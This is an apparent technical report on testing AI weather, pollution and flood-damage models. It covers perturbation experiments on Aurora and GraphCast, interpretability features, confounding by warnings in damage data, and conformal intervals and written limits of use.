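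Aurora did worse on when and where the effects appeared. When Hu and colleagues added 100 ppb of nitrogen oxides to a single column of air over Beijing, the predicted NO₂ changed across East Asia and India within 12 hours. Even a jet stream of 50 m/s carries air only about 2,200 km in that time, and Delhi is 3,800 km upwind. After three days the changes had reached the Middle East.

Aurora has therefore learned that nitrogen oxides suppress ozone in the short run, but not the limits on the size and reach of that effect. Its accuracy on individual pollutants did not reveal this gap. A city could reasonably use Aurora to forecast tomorrow's ozone, but not to estimate how a cut in traffic would affect ozone levels.

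### Looking inside the network

When developers publish a model's weights, testers can also examine the calculation itself. GraphCast has 16 processing layers, and in each of them 512 numbers describe every one of 40,962 points on the globe. A single number seldom corresponds to anything recognisable, because it takes part in representing many things. A sparse autoencoder is a smaller network that searches for meaningful combinations. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, used one as follows:

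1. They ran GraphCast on 40 years of ERA5 and recorded the 512 numbers at every point in the eighth layer.
2. They trained the autoencoder to rebuild each set of numbers, v, from a dictionary of 4,096 patterns, or features: v ≈ b + Σ αᵢwᵢ. Here wᵢ is a feature, αᵢ is its strength at that point and b is a constant. At most 32 of the strengths may differ from zero, which pushes each feature towards a distinct meaning.
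3. They compared the places and times at which each feature was active with records of real weather.
4. They changed the strength of one feature while GraphCast was running and let the forecast continue.

Some features followed tropical cyclones, atmospheric rivers or the extent of sea ice, although GraphCast receives no data on ice. Others matched GraphCast's own grid. Features with a daily or yearly cycle also appeared in an untrained copy with random weights, so finding such a cycle is not enough to show that the model learned it in training.

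The best cyclone feature had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single number. If the feature's precision and recall are equal, about half the points it marks lie outside cyclones, and it misses about half the points inside them.

To find out whether the feature affects forecasts, MacMillan and Ouellette multiplied its strength by factors from 0.5 to 1.5 throughout a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida in 2021. The hurricane became stronger or weaker along with the feature and followed roughly the same track, but at 1.5 it grew out of control. At moderate settings, the storm's wind and pressure stayed in balance, whereas Sun and colleagues had found that balance broken in FourCastNet's cyclones. The model's later layers may have restored the balance, however, so this result doesn't prove that the feature itself represents a physically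 complete hurricane. AI models also don't maintain the balance reliably. Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* describes simulated storms that looked convincing but departed from it near the centre. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026) extends the search for cyclone features to all 16 of GraphCast's layers.

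Hu and colleagues went further with Aurora by removing the contribution of selected features everywhere. Of 475,136 features, they tested the ten that accounted for the largest share of the activity at any one point. Removing the top feature changed forecast surface ozone by 0.84 ppb on average worldwide and by up to 24 ppb in single grid cells. It also changed the other pollutants, with sharp edges along coastlines that match no chemical process. The feature clearly helps to produce the forecast, but nobody can say what it represents. In the deepest parts of the network, the autoencoders also reproduced only about 78–79% of the variation, so the method misses some of the calculation.

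### What a correct response leaves open

As at Oroville, an altered input may describe an atmosphere that cannot exist. The distance between the 1,000 and 500 hPa pressure surfaces depends on the average temperature T of the air between them:

Z₅₀₀ − Z₁₀₀₀ = (R_d T/g) ln(1000/500),

where R_d is the gas constant for dry air, 287 J/(kg K), and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Each degree of warming adds about 20 m, so raising only the temperature gives the model contradictory inputs. An unbalanced input is still useful when theory predicts how the imbalance should disappear, as in the experiment with the 500 hPa surface.

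A tester also can't change a variable that the model doesn't receive. When Hu and colleagues added only 0.5 ppb of nitrogen oxides, Aurora forecast more ozone in parts of South America, central Africa and Southeast Asia. Chemists would expect this where vegetation releases plenty of organic compounds. But Aurora has no data on those compounds and may associate the response with the location or the weather. If so, it would forecast the same response even if the forest had been cleared. Aurora also lost most of the smoke plume from a fire in Galicia within a day, perhaps partly because it receives no data on fire emissions after the forecast starts.

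A correct response does not prove that the model has learned the correct mechanism. The best a tester can do is look for cases where rival explanations predict different responses, such as the same change in another season or at another latitude.

### Good statistics with the wrong response

Reproducing normal variability is even weaker evidence that a model responds to causes. Suppose A and B each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. If the noise is normally distributed, the data would look the same whether A drives B (B = 0.8A + noise) or B drives A (A = 0.8B + noise). But raising A by one unit raises B by 0.8 in the first case and leaves it unchanged in the second.

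Falasca (2025), in *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators*, studied this problem in a simple three-variable climate model. A neural network trained on all three variables reproduced both their normal behaviour and their response to external forcing. In a harder version, two variables changed much faster than the third, and the network received only the slow one. It matched the slow variable's normal distribution, but its response to forcing faded too slowly because the missing variables still influenced the slow one. Averaging the data over short periods brought the response much closer to the correct one. Real climate data omit far more than two variables, and there is no general rule for choosing which ones a model needs.

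Falasca recommends measuring the impulse response. The tester briefly changes one variable, repeats the run many times, and records how the average of every variable changes afterwards. For small changes, the responses can be added together. If one day's extra rain raises a river by 3 units that day, 2 the next and 1 the day after, the same extra rain on three successive days should raise it by 3, 5 and 6 units on those days. The sum becomes inaccurate once the change is large enough to alter the process, for example by saturating the soil.

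The spread of outcomes needs the same check as the average. Two of Falasca's networks gave the same average response, but only one reproduced the change in variance. For a normally distributed variable with a variance of 1, raising the mean from 0 to 0.5 increases the chance of exceeding 2 from 2.3% to 6.7%. If the variance also rises to 1.5, the chance is 11%. A service that issues a warning when the chance reaches 10% would not issue one if its model captured only the shift in the mean.

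Full-scale climate models show similar failures. Falasca cites an experiment on ACE2, an AI climate model trained on ERA5, in which researchers warmed the sea surface one region at a time. ACE2 got the size of the resulting change in the Earth's radiation wrong. Later work addressed this problem, but correcting one response does not correct others.

### Choosing the tests

The table lists tests for several kinds of model. A tester should choose those that involve the inputs most likely to change in the intended use.

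| Test | Expected response | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Add a local disturbance to a steady atmosphere | Effects spread no faster than waves or winds can carry them | The model links distant places without a physical connection |
| Remove the moisture from a developing hurricane | The storm weakens | Intensity forecasts may be wrong in unusually dry or moist air |
| Add rain to saturated ground | Flow rises, and the share of rain that runs off does not fall | The model may underestimate floods larger than those in its training data |
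| Strengthen the coastal wind but not the rain | River flow does not change | The forecast depends on an association that some storms will break |
| Warm the starting air, with and without adjusting the pressure heights | The warmth persists and moisture rises by about 7% per degree | If only the unadjusted run fails, suspect the input; if both fail, do not rely on the model in a warmer climate |
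| Add nitrogen oxides over one city | Ozone and NO₂ change nearby and downwind, and never fall below zero | The model cannot support decisions about emissions |
| Scale or switch off an internal feature | The weather it appears to represent changes, and little else does | The feature's label is wrong or incomplete |
| Push one input briefly in many runs | The mean and the spread both change as in a trusted reference | Warning probabilities may be wrong when conditions change |

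## Testing the step from hazard to damage

Impact models are harder to test than hazard models. A gauge measures every flood in the same way, but damage records depend on who was exposed, how they had prepared and whether anyone reported the loss.

### Damage curves and learned models

The traditional impact model is a depth–damage curve, which gives the share of a building's value that a given depth of water destroys. The total damage is

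D = Σ Vᵢ v(hᵢ),

where Vᵢ is the value of building i, hᵢ the depth of water there and v the curve for that type of building. Analysts fit these curves to surveys of past floods or draw them from expert judgement. Health researchers use a similar curve for heat. It gives the relative risk of death at each temperature, compared with the temperature at which the fewest people die.

A learned damage model can use more inputs than flood depth. In *Flood damage functions for rice*, Bill-Weilandt, Sairam and colleagues (2025) used surveys of farmers in Thailand and Myanmar to predict the share of a rice crop that a flood destroys. A curve based on depth alone was wrong by 26.3 percentage points on average. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, also used the flood's duration and the crop's growth stage, and its average error was 20.3 points. Adding these inputs to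 a Bayesian regression cut its error from 24.4 to 22.3 points, so part of the random forest's gain came from the extra inputs.

These errors would probably be larger for a new flood, because the team split the farms at random and the same flood could appear in both training and test data. An older formula for Myanmar had an error of 23.3 points on the combined data. The random forest did no better than this formula when the team trained it only on the data behind the formula, but the formula had an advantage because its developers had fitted it to the same farms.

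Even this much testing is unusual. Bill-Weilandt and colleagues found 20 earlier damage models for rice. The models' developers reported validating 40% of them and testing only one in another region. None of the models gave probabilities.

### How a small depth error becomes a large damage error

On a hypothetical street, water does no damage until it is 0.5 m deep and reaches the floors of the houses. Damage then rises steadily to 30% of a house's value at 0.8 m, then by only 10 percentage points for each further metre. The table shows the effect of a forecast that is 10 cm too low.

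| Actual depth | Forecast depth | Depth error | Actual damage | Estimated damage | Damage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 m | 0.55 m | 15% | 15% | 5% | 67% |
| 1.50 m | 1.40 m | 7% | 37% | 36% | 3% |

For small errors,

relative damage error ≈ [h v′(h)/v(h)] × relative depth error,

where v′ is the slope of the curve. The factor in brackets is 4.3 at 0.65 m and 0.4 at 1.5 m. A hazard model that just meets a 10% pass mark for depth could therefore put the damage 43% too low in the shallower flood.

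The bend in the curve also matters when the forecast is an ensemble. If the depth is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6 m, the average depth is 0.5 m, and the curve gives no damage at that depth. But the average damage is 5%, because the deeper flood would cause 10% damage. Around the upper bend, using the average depth overestimates the damage instead. Depths of 0.7 and 0.9 m give an average damage of 25.5%, while their average depth gives 30%. The analyst should therefore run the impact model on each ensemble member separately and then average the damages.

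Testers need to run the impact model twice, once with the observed flood depth and once with the forecast depth. The first run isolates the error in the damage curve, and the second measures the error a user would face. A good result on the second run alone may be luck, because a forecast that is too shallow can cancel out a curve that is too steep.

Hazard errors also affect damage estimates more in some places than in others. *Comparative Analysis of TELEMAC-2D Models on Agricultural Flood Damage Estimates* (2025) ran several flood models for the same farmland. The models largely agreed on the location of damage from a 2021 flood, but differed in some areas for a 2019 flood. Damage costs were highest in fields with the most vulnerable crops, such as orchards, so an error in flood depth there would distort the total most.

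### What damage records leave out

Satellite images can help check how complete damage records are. Blando (2026), in *Ranking the wrong places*, compared satellite images of floods with a register of flood losses by Italian province. When satellites detected water in a province during a flood, the register contained a loss only 22.5% of the time. In a wider set of European floods, recorded losses were more likely where the flooded area was larger, so the missing losses probably come mostly from smaller floods. A developer who enters missing records as zero damage would train the model to treat many real floods as harmless.

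Blando found that income per head explains 84% of the variation in private insurance premiums across Italian provinces, so a model trained on insurance claims would learn mostly from richer places. Other sources don't easily fill such gaps. Farajpoor and Narimani point out that predicting surface water is different from predicting structural damage, so a flood map can't replace a damage survey. Camps-Valls and colleagues describe using language models to detect impacts in news coverage, but those data would leave out any damage that journalists didn't report.

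Surveys can also miss households that avoided all losses because of a warning. *Knowing What to Do Substantially Improves the Effectiveness of Flood Early Warning* (Kreibich, Hudson and Merz, 2021) used telephone interviews that continued only if the German household had lost money. Suppose 100 households without a warning each lose 12,000 euros, while among another 100 with a warning, 40 lose nothing and 60 lose 10,000 euros each. The warning saves an average of 6,000 euros per household, but a survey of only those with losses would find a saving of 2,000.

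### Moving a model to a new flood or country

Even an excellent damage curve gives a poor estimate if the flood depths fed into it are wrong. *Fusing Earth observation embeddings and spaceborne terrain with meteorological forcing*, a 2026 study that used 5,689 high-water marks from 39 floods, describes a model that estimates peak flood depth six hours ahead. Within floods and regions represented in its training data, the model could estimate both how deep the water was and which places were deepest. It could do neither on 11 withheld floods, including those from hurricanes Florence, Maria and Helene, so damage estimates based on its depths would also be poor for a new storm.

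Borrowing a damage curve from another country can be just as risky. Bill-Weilandt and colleagues cite a case in Thailand where a damage model from the Philippines estimated about eight times the loss that one from Myanmar did. Crops in different countries may be at different growth stages when floods arrive. In the team's own data, floods mostly hit young plants in Myanmar and reproducing plants in Thailand. Many crop models use the time of year in place of the growth stage, which ties them to the local planting calendar.

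A model can also be good at predicting where a flood will cause damage but poor at predicting who will suffer most from it. Blando tested these two abilities separately for nine ways of ranking Italian provinces, using damage recorded after each of 11 dates from 2010 to 2020.

| Ranking | Share of later damage in its top ten provinces | Correlation with losses from the same water |
|---|---|---|
| National flood hazard map | 44% | 0.29 |
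| Machine learning on the vulnerability index's components | 30% | 0.48 |
| Random choice | 20% | 0 |
| The EU's published vulnerability index | 16% | 0.03 |

The published index did worse than chance on location and barely better than chance on vulnerability, because it mostly measures economic development. Its components contained useful information, which the machine learning model extracted by training on past losses. The map's lead is less certain than it looks, because the version tested dates from 2021, later than all 11 dates, and the test periods overlap. Across Europe the improvements were smaller. Even so, a single score for total damage would have hidden the difference between the two abilities.

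### Scenarios in which the town changes

Scenarios for testing a hazard model change the weather. Testing an impact model also requires scenarios in which the weather stays the same and the people or buildings change. Simple reasoning is often enough to work out limits on the resulting damage.

| Scenario | What changes | What the estimate should do |
|---|---|---|
| A new levee | The levee keeps out floods below its top, unless it breaks | Fall to zero for those floods, but not for higher ones |
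| A grown suburb | Twice as many similar houses stand in the same depth of water | Double |
| A power cut during heat | Fans and air conditioning stop | Rise above the estimate for the same heat with power |
| Two hazards at once | A storm damages a house before a flood reaches it | Lie between the larger single loss and the full value of the house |

The first two scenarios can occur together. If a levee encourages building on the land behind it, a flood that overtops it may do more damage than the same flood would have done before the levee was built. A model trained only on data from the town before the levee would not account for the levee's protection or the extra houses.

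In the power-cut scenario, a model that receives only the temperature will predict the same number of deaths with and without electricity. Testing the model on past heatwaves won't reveal this fault if the power stayed on throughout. Testers can check whether predicted deaths rise when the power fails, but it is harder to establish how much they should rise. Places with little air conditioning offer some guidance, although their residents may be more used to heat.

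Adding separate damage estimates for two hazards can give an impossible total. If wind alone would destroy 60% of a house's value and flooding alone would also destroy 60%, the sum is 120%. If the flood instead destroys 60% of the value left after the wind, the total is 84%. The true figure could be higher, for example if rain enters through the broken roof.

Developers should also be careful about how much protection they assume flood defences provide. Blando compared 882 Italian municipalities that completed their first flood defence between 2016 and 2021 with 2,122 others whose works finished later or not at all. Before completion, the first group needed emergency public works in 20% of years. In the three years afterwards, the chance of needing them fell by 1.1 percentage points relative to the comparison group, with a 90% interval from a fall of 3.7 to a rise of 1.4. This result doesn't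 support a model that assumes a large immediate benefit. It doesn't show that defences fail either, and emergency works are only a rough guide to damage.

### Heat deaths as people adapt

The relation between temperature and deaths can change within a few decades. In *The effectiveness of heat prevention plans in reducing heat-related mortality across Europe*, Urban, Huber and colleagues (2025) fitted separate curves of this relation for successive three-year periods in 102 locations in 14 countries. The table gives the relative risk of death on very hot days (the 99th percentile of temperatures from May to September).

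| Region | 1990–1992 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Southern Europe | 2.03 | 1.48 |
| Western Europe | 1.58 | 1.34 |
| Eastern Europe | 1.27 | 1.45 |
| Northern Europe | 1.09 | 1.32 |

A relative risk of 2.03 means 103% more deaths than at the safest temperature. A model still using the early curve for southern Europe would predict more than twice the current excess of 48%. In northern Europe, the early curve would give less than a third of the current excess, though the early estimate there is uncertain. Pooling the regions might partly cancel these errors, so the latest years need a separate score for each region.

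In Spain, the summer of 2025 was 0.1 °C hotter than that of 2022, but heatwaves caused 908 fewer deaths, according to *How does geographical scale affect the effectiveness of public health heat-wave prevention* (Linares, López-Bueno and colleagues, 2026). Spain had introduced more local heat alerts, which may have helped, but comparing two summers can't separate their effect from that of other causes.

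Effective protection can make heat look harmless in health records. *Suitable temperature indicator for adverse health impacts in sub-tropical cities* found no significant link between daily maximum temperature and the health outcomes it studied in Hong Kong, and suggests that the city's hot-weather warnings, in use since 2000, may be one reason. A model trained on such records could lead people to conclude wrongly that the warnings are unnecessary.

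### When warnings distort the record

Agencies are more likely to issue warnings before severe floods, which also cause more damage, so severity is a confounder. In this invented example, severe and mild floods are equally common.

| Flood | Share with a warning | Loss without a warning | Loss with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 90% | 20 | 12 |
| Mild | 10% | 5 | 3 |

The average losses are

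with a warning: 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 3 = 11.1

without a warning: 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5.

Comparing floods of the same severity shows that warnings reduce the loss by 8 in severe floods and by 2 in mild ones, or by 5 on average. When severe and mild floods are grouped together, warnings appear to increase the loss by 4.6.

A model trained on data that included warnings but not flood severity would estimate that warnings increase losses. If the agency stopped issuing warnings because of this estimate, the average loss over all floods would rise from 8.8 to 12.5.

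A model trained on flood severity but not on warnings makes a less obvious mistake. For a severe flood, it predicts a loss of 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 20 = 12.8. This is correct on average as long as the agency keeps issuing warnings as before, so the model would pass a test on withheld floods from the same period. Now suppose the agency starts issuing warnings only when the predicted loss exceeds 15. It stops warning of severe floods, and the loss from them rises to 20. If developers retrain the model on those floods, it predicts 20 and the warnings resume. The loss then falls to 12, and after the next retraining the model predicts 12, so the warnings stop again.

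Reichstein and colleagues describe a feedback in which the response to a warning changes the impact, which should in turn change the warning. This matters for systems such as Climate RADAR, which Lim (2026) presents in *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* as a way to turn a risk index into advice such as evacuation messages. Lim's simulations, 52-person user study and municipal pilot measured how people responded. The index draws partly on past disaster records, so testing it would also require knowing which of those disasters came with a warning.

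The remedy is to predict the loss from each forecast flood with and without a warning, and to issue a warning when it would reduce the loss by more than the warning costs. In the example, if a warning costs 3, the agency should warn of severe floods but not mild ones. There may be too little data to estimate both losses. Of 40 floods, 20 would be severe, and only two of those would have come without a warning. If the agency had warned of every severe flood, the records would contain no direct evidence of the loss from a severe flood without a warning.

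### What warnings achieve

The same confounding affects real studies. In San Diego County, days with a heat alert were typically 5–8 °C hotter than other days. In *Heat alerts and emergency department utilization*, Luque-García, Enaworu and colleagues (2026) adjusted for the day's maximum temperature, but still found 22% more heat-related emergency visits under the milder kind of alert and 36% more under the more serious one. They note that forecasters may have known about dangers that the maximum temperature doesn't capture. Alerts may also prompt people to seek care, so more visits could mean that the alerts are working.

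Two other designs can reduce this problem. Matching compares days with similar temperatures, some with an alert and some without. Luque-García and colleagues describe a matched study of 20 US cities that found no overall reduction in deaths and a reduction in only one city, Philadelphia. Difference-in-differences compares the change in outcomes where a new policy applies with the change where it does not. Researchers using this design found fewer hospital admissions for heat illness among older people after New York lowered its alert threshold in 2008. *Lethal Heat and Humidity Events* recommends studying such threshold changes because they help to isolate the effect of one part of a heat plan.

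For floods, the best evidence concerns how people respond to warnings. Kreibich and colleagues analysed 4,468 cases of household loss from six German floods between 2002 and 2013. They matched households on water depth, flood duration, past precautions, flood experience and other characteristics. A warning at least an hour ahead had no significant effect on losses, even when it contained helpful information. When people also said they had known what to do, the loss of household contents was 4 percentage points (about 3,800 euros) lower, against an average loss of 21%. Building losses were 2 points (about 10,000 euros) lower, against an average of 11%, though this result was significant with only three of the five matching methods.

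The interviews took place months after the floods, so people who lost little may have been more likely to say they had known what to do. That would exaggerate the benefit, whereas leaving out households that saved everything would understate it. *FLEMOflash* (2025), a damage model for flash floods, gives much larger reductions of 77% for buildings and 55% for contents among households in deep water that knew exactly what to do. These are model estimates for a different kind of flood, and a developer shouldn't apply them to slower river floods without a separate test.

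Evidence is stronger for whole heat prevention plans than for single alerts. After allowing for regional trends, Urban and colleagues estimate that the plans cut deaths from extreme heat by 25.2% (95% interval 19.8–31.9%), avoiding about 14,551 deaths in the locations studied. Other changes that happened at the same time could explain some of this reduction. An earlier comparison of nine cities found that heat risk fell after 2003 in Rome and Paris, which had introduced plans, but also in Athens, which had not.

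Most of the evidence is weaker. *Evaluating the socioeconomic benefits of heat-health warning systems* reviewed 23 studies and found only four with an experimental or other causal design. The evidence also covers few places. In *Evaluation of community-based heat adaptation interventions*, all three studies of heat warnings and deaths came from the United States and Canada, and only one of 16 studies of heat action plans came from a low- or middle-income country, India. Developers elsewhere will often have to borrow an estimate of what warnings achieve, which carries the same risk as borrowing a damage curve.

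## Turning test results into written limits of use

By this stage the tester has separate results: errors on withheld floods, scores on records, scenarios passed and failed, and responses that did or did not make physical sense. A forecaster on duty during a storm has no time to weigh them, so the tester turns them into limits of use, which are written conditions under which nobody should rely on the model's output alone.

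### Sorting conditions into three ranges

In the permitted range, the model met its pass mark on real events withheld from training, and the service uses its forecast as it stands. In the supervised range, the evidence is weaker, perhaps because it comes from constructed scenarios or because the model only just passed, so the service also needs a second model or a forecaster's judgement. The service does not use the model in any other conditions, including those in which it failed and those nobody has tested.

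When results differ between conditions, the tester should set a separate limit for each condition instead of averaging the results. For example, a model might work for rain up to 120% of the training maximum on normal soil, but only up to 105% on saturated soil. Some failures rule out a use in any weather. Aurora's inconsistent chemistry, for example, is a reason not to use it for decisions about emissions.

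The limits must also include the region. *Physics-guided Emulators Reveal Resilience and Fragility under Operational Latencies and Outages* (2025) trained a separate river-flow model for each of 18 US regions and tested it on the others. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always forecasting the average flow, the median score was 0.88 in the training region and 0.44 elsewhere. About a quarter of the scores elsewhere were below zero.

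### How little a clean record proves

Suppose a model fails in a share p of events. The chance that it gets through n independent events without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model is tested on 30 floods without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 9.5%, so it could still fail almost one time in ten. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 floods without a failure, or 299 years of testing on a river with one testable flood a year.

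Dividing the events among several conditions weakens the evidence further. If only ten of the 30 floods occurred on saturated ground, the bound for saturated ground is 26%. Running thousands of scenarios can show where a model fails, but not how often it will fail on real floods, because the tester chose the scenarios.

The formula also assumes that the events are independent, which neighbouring grid cells in one heatwave are not. The same mass of hot air covers them all, so a forecast that is too cool in one cell is usually too cool in the next. For m cells whose errors have a correlation of ρ with one another, the equivalent number of independent cases is roughly

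m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

A heatwave covering 300 cells with a correlation of 0.9 counts as only about 1.1 independent cases, so ten such heatwaves count as about 11, even though they contain 3,000 cells. A tester who treated each cell as an independent case would put the bound on the failure rate at 0.1%, when it should be about 24%.

### Measuring how unfamiliar the inputs are

Written limits cover only the conditions the tester thought of. An automatic check can also compare each new forecast's inputs with the training data, but Kelp and colleagues describe reliable safeguards of this kind as an open problem.

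One such check is the area of applicability, which Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, developed for environmental maps. It marks where the inputs are similar enough to the training data for the model's tested error to hold. The calculation has four steps:

1. Rescale each input by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its training standard deviation. Multiply the result by the input's importance in the model.
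2. For a new case k, find the distance dₖ to the nearest training case. This is the square root of the summed squared differences between their rescaled inputs.
3. Divide by d̄, the average distance between all pairs of training cases. The result is the dissimilarity index, DIₖ = dₖ/d̄.
4. Calculate the index for every training case too, using the nearest case outside its own fold (the group withheld together in testing). The threshold is the largest of these values after discarding outliers.

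*Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (2026) gives the usual rule for outliers. The cut-off is Q₃ + 1.5 × (Q₃ − Q₁), where Q₁ and Q₃ are the lower and upper quartiles of the training values. For example, quartiles of 0.3 and 0.5 give a cut-off of 0.8.

In their preprint, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) instead set the threshold at the 95th percentile and tested the method on 972 simulated maps with known true values. In one example, the model's cross-validated error was 0.08, while its true error was 0.07 inside the area of applicability and 0.38 outside it.

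The area and the error should be reported together, because both depend on how the tester splits the data. In another simulation, the training points lay in 50 clusters. Random folds gave an error of 0.021 and a small area, while withholding whole clusters gave an error of 0.039 and a much larger area. Each estimate was close to the true error within its own area (0.024 and 0.043). A developer who quoted the random-split error for the larger area would understate the true error by about half. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) recommends choosing folds whose distances from the training data match those of the cases the model will be used to predict.

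The index can miss a dangerous storm if the model has many inputs. For example, a storm's rain might be three standard deviations above that of the nearest training case. If rain is the only input and is normally distributed, the average distance between training cases is about 1.1, and the index is 2.7. If the model has nine other independent, equally important inputs and the storm matches the training case exactly on all of them, the average distance rises to about 4.4 and the index falls to 0.7. A threshold of 0.8 would then accept the storm, so the service should keep a separate limit on rain.

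The nearest training case may also be an isolated one. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) addresses this by counting how many training cases lie within the threshold. But no measure of the inputs alone can detect a change such as a new dam. The index can also raise false alarms because, as Shi (2024) notes in *Approaches for enhancing extrapolability in process-based and data-driven models in hydrology*, an unfamiliar input need not reduce accuracy if the model hardly uses it. The index is best used to flag forecasts for a person to check. A low value should never be a reason to extend the limits, and Farajpoor and Narimani also warn that this analysis does not replace an independent test.

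### Building an interval from past errors

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to put an interval around each new forecast. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the standard version. For a flood peak it works like this:

1. Set aside n calibration floods that the model did not train on.
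2. Calculate the size of the model's error on each one, and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, such as 0.1 for a 90% interval. Let q be the k-th smallest error, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For each new forecast f, give the interval from f − q to f + q.

If the new flood and the calibration floods are independent draws from the same distribution, the interval contains the true peak with probability at least 1 − α. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 errors, so this holds even for a poor model, although its intervals will be wide.

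A 99% interval needs at least 99 calibration cases. With 99, k is ⌈100 × 0.99⌉ = 99, so q is the largest past error. With 98, k is ⌈99 × 0.99⌉ = 99, but there are only 98 errors. Thirty floods can support an interval of at most 30/31, or 96.8%. A higher level requires extrapolating beyond the observed errors. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes a method that does this by fitting a curve to the largest errors, but its guarantee relies on further assumptions and is only approximate in finite samples.

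Even 99 cases are a bare minimum. The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the tester might have drawn, so an interval built on any one set may cover fewer outcomes than intended. From the distribution that Angelopoulos and Bates give, a 99% interval built on 99 cases has about a 5% chance of containing fewer than 97% of future outcomes, and so of missing more than three times as many as intended.

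The guarantee is also an average over easy and hard cases. *Flood Risk Follows Valleys, Not Grids* (2026) applied conformal prediction to a map of flash-flood risk in Himachal Pradesh, India, with a target of 90%. On data from a later year, the intervals contained the outcome 82.9% of the time overall, but 96.3% in areas the model rated low-risk and 45.3% in those it rated high-risk. Noisy satellite labels may explain part of the gap, but anyone who saw only the overall figure would have trusted the map far too much in the high-risk areas, where accuracy matters most.

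Calibrating each group separately corrects this, provided the groups are defined by something known when the forecast is issued, such as forecast rain. Each group then needs enough cases of its own. For example, a 99% interval for the heavy-rain group requires 99 heavy-rain floods.

### What weighted and adaptive versions recover

The guarantee fails when conditions change, because past errors no longer represent future ones. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) restores it for one kind of change, in which the mix of inputs shifts but the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same. The method weights each calibration case by how common its inputs are now divided by how common they were before.

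Suppose 80 of 100 calibration floods fell on normal ground and 20 on saturated ground, and the agency now expects an even split. The weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that weighting costs some reliability, because it reduces the effective number of cases. By the usual estimate, that number is

(Σw)² / Σw² = 100² / 156.25 = 64.

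Weighting cannot help with a storm heavier than any in the calibration data, because there is no past error from a comparable storm to weight more heavily. *KMM-CP* (2026) formally requires new inputs to fall where calibration inputs could also have fallen. Weighting also does not help after a new dam opens, because the same rain then leads to a different flood.

Adaptive versions make no assumption about what has changed. They widen the interval after a miss and narrow it slightly after a success. If c is the padding added to each end, the update is

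new c = old c + η(miss − α),

where "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the step. For a 90% interval, a miss adds 0.9η and a success subtracts 0.1η, so the padding settles when there is one miss for every nine successes. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) proves that such a method reaches its target rate in the long run, whatever the data do.

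Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, applied conformal prediction to GenCast, AIFS and NeuralGCM, a hybrid of AI and physics. For forecasts from 2022 to 2024, coverage came within one percentage point of the target within days. But all three models' original intervals did worse on extremes (days above the 95th percentile for the place and date), and the adjustment improved them only marginally for extreme rain. The long-run guarantee doesn't apply to extremes as a separate group.

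A further problem for a flood town is that the method widens the interval only after a miss. Suppose the upper end of the interval is 290 m³/s too low for the largest floods and η is 50 m³/s. Each miss adds 45 m³/s of padding, so closing the gap would take seven missed floods in a row. In simulations with an abrupt change, *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) found that several adaptive methods adjusted poorly. Its own method, which also revises past errors, stayed close to the target, but it too needs outcomes from after the change. Adaptive intervals therefore suit daily temperature better than rare floods.

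### When two models agree

A service can also run a second model and call in a forecaster whenever the two differ by more than a set amount. A large difference means at least one model must be wrong, but agreement is much weaker evidence that both are right, since models with the same inputs, training data or design may make the same mistake. GraphCast, FuXi and SFNO, which Almeida and colleagues compared, have different designs but were all trained on ERA5. If ERA5 smooths out a type of storm, all three may underpredict it.

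Agreement between two models' forecasts reduces uncertainty less when the models share errors. Suppose each model's error is s + u, where s is shared and u is the model's own, and all the parts are independent and normally distributed. The difference between the two forecasts depends only on the two values of u, so it gives no information about s. Suppose also that each model's error has a standard deviation of 100 m³/s. If 80% of the variance is shared and the two forecasts agree exactly, the remaining error still has a standard deviation of 95 m³/s. If nothing were shared, it would be 71 m³/s.

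The spread of a single model's ensemble has the same weakness. Asch and colleagues note that even an unlimited number of members would not remove errors built into the model. Meyer and Pebesma found that disagreement among the 500 decision trees in their model did not match the pattern of its true errors, whereas the dissimilarity index correlated with those errors at 0.71.

The best second model therefore works differently from the first, such as a physics-based model alongside a neural network. But in the invented town, both river models use the same rainfall forecast. If that forecast is 30% too low, the models may agree closely and both miss the flood.

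### Limits for the invented river

The invented river's AI model passed at 120% of the training maximum for rain and failed at 140%. If it also passed on withheld floods with rain up to that maximum, the town's limits might be as follows.

| Heaviest rain in the forecast, % of training maximum | Forecast the town uses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | AI model | Passed on withheld floods |
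| 100 to 120 | Both models, with a forecaster choosing between them | Passed on one scaled storm, by a narrow margin |
| Above 120 | Physics-based model and a forecaster, without the AI model | Failed at 140 |

The search for the mildest failure put the breaking point at about 123%, but the limit stays at 120% because even the pass at 120% would become a failure if the physics-based peak were slightly too low. The scaled storms all used the soil conditions from one winter storm, so the middle row doesn't cover saturated ground. Until someone tests this combination, rain above 100% on saturated ground belongs in the bottom row.

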